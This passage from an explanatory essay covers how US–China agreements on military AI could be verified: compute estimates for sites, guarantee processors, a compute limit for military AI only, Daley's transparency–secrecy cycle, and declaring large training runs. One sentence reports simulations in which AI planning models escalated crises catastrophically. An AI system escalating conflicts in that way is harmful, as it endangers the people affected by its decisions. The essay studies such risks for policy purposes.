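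Outsiders can still learn something about a site without entering it, and Barnett suggests using satellite pictures, power supplies and sales records. If these sources gave as wide a range for a classified site as for Horinger, a rival would estimate that the site needed 25 to 97 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The rival would then know that the run was possible, but not whether it had happened.

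As a compromise, each side could keep a small amount of uninspected military computing at declared sites. With 5,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly two years. An army could do much other work with those chips, but the agreement would still limit the largest models.

Exempting military sites altogether would be riskier, because the same cluster may serve commercial customers, an intelligence agency and the army. If military work exempted a site from inspection, a government could exempt any site by moving some military work there. If shared sites were still inspected, inspectors would gain access to military secrets in civilian buildings.

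A record of operations would not show what the work was for. Adapting a model to a given amount of text takes the same number of operations whether the text comes from medical textbooks or artillery manuals. An inspector would have to see the data or the finished model to tell the difference.

To get round this for new models, Petrie and colleagues suggest using guarantee processors to encrypt each model so that only approved chips in known civilian data centres could run it. A state could then show that its army was not secretly using its civilian models. The method would have to be in place before training began, and it could not help with models whose weights are already public.

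They also consider putting guarantee processors in drones to confirm what limits the software places on the drones' behaviour, but they call this speculative. An army could replace the chip once a war began, and they describe preventing that as very difficult.

### A limit for military systems only

Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting compute only for military AI, with tamper-resistant safeguards and a monitoring system that covers all participating countries. They prefer this to the usual proposal of limiting compute for all frontier models, which is contentious because it might harm innovation, privacy and competition.

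The proposal rests on the admittedly untested hypothesis that compute tracks particular risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally. If so, limiting computing operations would be a reasonable substitute for limiting danger directly. The proposal calls for research on how compute affects abilities in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

A good test would be to train a series of systems for the same military task, differing only in compute, and measure the harm each might cause. Researchers could count how often planning models escalated in simulated crises, and how often weapons attacked the wrong target. They would then do the same for civilian tasks. The hypothesis would gain support if risk rose steeply with compute, and more steeply for military tasks than for civilian ones. A compute limit would be useful only if systems below it also posed little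 risk.

The existing evidence is unfavourable to using chips to check an agreement on autonomous weapons. Training the small YOLOv5 recognition model takes only about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming two days on one V100 at a third of its rated speed. This operation count is less than a hundred-thousandth of the lower limit in the table. Training with more compute might even make a weapon safer for civilians, if its model learned to tell a bus from an army lorry.

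Strategic planning is a more promising case, because it relies on large models. But the experiments so far compare different companies' products rather than versions that differ only in compute. Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not remove the risk of catastrophic behaviour in simulations, but this does not show that more compute increases that risk.

A limit on computing power must also specify whose training counts. Suppose an army downloads a model that a civilian company trained with 10²⁵ operations and adapts it with another 10¹⁹. If the limit counts only the army's own work, it misses nearly all the compute behind the system. If it also counts the company's work, it becomes a rule about which models an army may run, and an army could break that rule undetected with a few servers in a headquarters. Limiting the proposal to military systems spares civilian developers,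 but inspectors must then distinguish military from civilian use, which the hardware does not show.

Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons, for which decades of talks have produced no formal verification system. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for a dangerous AI model. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for arms control and that states might begin with confidence-building measures, which increase openness without limiting anyone's forces.

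### When better monitoring reveals too much

Even if the technology improves, agreement may not get easier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the familiar conflict between openness and secrecy is self-reinforcing in AI. An inspector who wants to know whether a cluster has stayed below a limit might ask about its chips, their connections and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

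Better analysis software makes this problem worse. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also work out when a laboratory runs its experiments and how often its machines fail. The inspected state has to consider what future software might extract from data its rival has stored, so it provides less. The rival becomes less certain and asks for more, while opponents of the agreement in that country present every remaining doubt as proof that verification has failed. The inspected state sees the new demands as confirmation of its fear of spying, and the cycle repeats.

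Governments can't use technology to determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that no instrument had produced either number. Later that year, both governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind for which inspectors were most needed.

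Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, stored and passed on. This would serve the same purpose for data as the covers did for warheads. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government, and no filter can stop a rival from combining the answers with its own intelligence.

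Daley also wants experts from both sides to test the equipment together before negotiators commit, so that both sides share an estimate of what it can detect and what information it leaks. Scientists did this for nuclear testing, but it took them two decades. Daley hopes for short, repeated trials. He expects these measures only to slow the cycle.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley tests his argument on a modest agreement. The United States and China could continue training models, but would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. The aim is to prevent either side from being surprised by the other's progress or mobilising in panic over a rumour. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that show any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could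 ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the site has the capacity estimated for Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of its rated speed, the site can perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A company declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations and reports that it used the remaining capacity to serve customers. The remaining 1.1 × 10²⁶ or so operations would be enough for a second, undeclared run of the same size.

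Total operations are therefore not enough to confirm that the rest of the work was inference, so the secretariat asks how much data moved between the chips and when. Those records might expose the company's methods and any work the site did for the PLA, so Beijing offers monthly totals instead. Washington replies that the totals could hide a training run, which puts the two governments in Daley's cycle.

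With a filter, equipment at the site would examine the detailed records and send out only a signed answer on whether any undeclared run there had passed the limit. Chinese engineers could confirm that nothing else left the building. American engineers would have to be equally sure that the equipment covered all the chips. Guarantee processors are meant to provide that assurance, but they do not exist yet.

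Timing matters as much as accuracy. A secret training run using the whole site would finish in 43 days, while a monthly report followed by a two-week dispute over access could take 44. By then the company would have a finished model and could have copied it, and Daley points out that detection would come too late to serve as a warning. He therefore calls for checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in stages, which might start with closer inspection and progress to loss of access to the other side's market.

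The agreement also needs two willing parties. A country that expects to stay only slightly ahead might value warning, because it could soon be the one surprised. But if a country thinks the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI will dominate permanently, it has a strong reason to hide its progress. Daley assumes the first situation but doesn't claim that it exists. Barnett suggests starting with a smaller step, such as each side telling the other where its major AI data centres are.

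### Which military uses the checks could cover

A duty to declare training runs has one advantage over a limit on military AI, which is that inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. A run above the limit counts whether the PLA or a shopping company ordered it. That determines which military uses the checks can reach:

| Military use | Hardware it needs | What the checks could establish |
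|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Tens of thousands of chips for weeks | Whether a run took place at a monitored site, and roughly how large it was |
| Running thousands of AI agents at once, for example in cyber operations | A large cluster | That the capacity exists, and its purpose only if inspectors can examine the programs |
| Adapting a published model | Sixteen chips for a few hours | Almost nothing |
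| Decision support in a headquarters or a nuclear command centre | A few servers at a secret site | Almost nothing |
| Recognising targets in a drone or missile | One on-board chip | Nothing, because the rules would not cover such chips |

The first row affects the others if governments go beyond declarations and limit training. An army that relies on adapting civilian models can't adapt one that nobody was allowed to train. This limit would restrict the capability of future planning and cyber tools without requiring inspectors to enter a headquarters. It wouldn't affect models that armies already have, and it would restrict civilian developers as tightly as military ones, which Fujimoto and Benz hoped to avoid.
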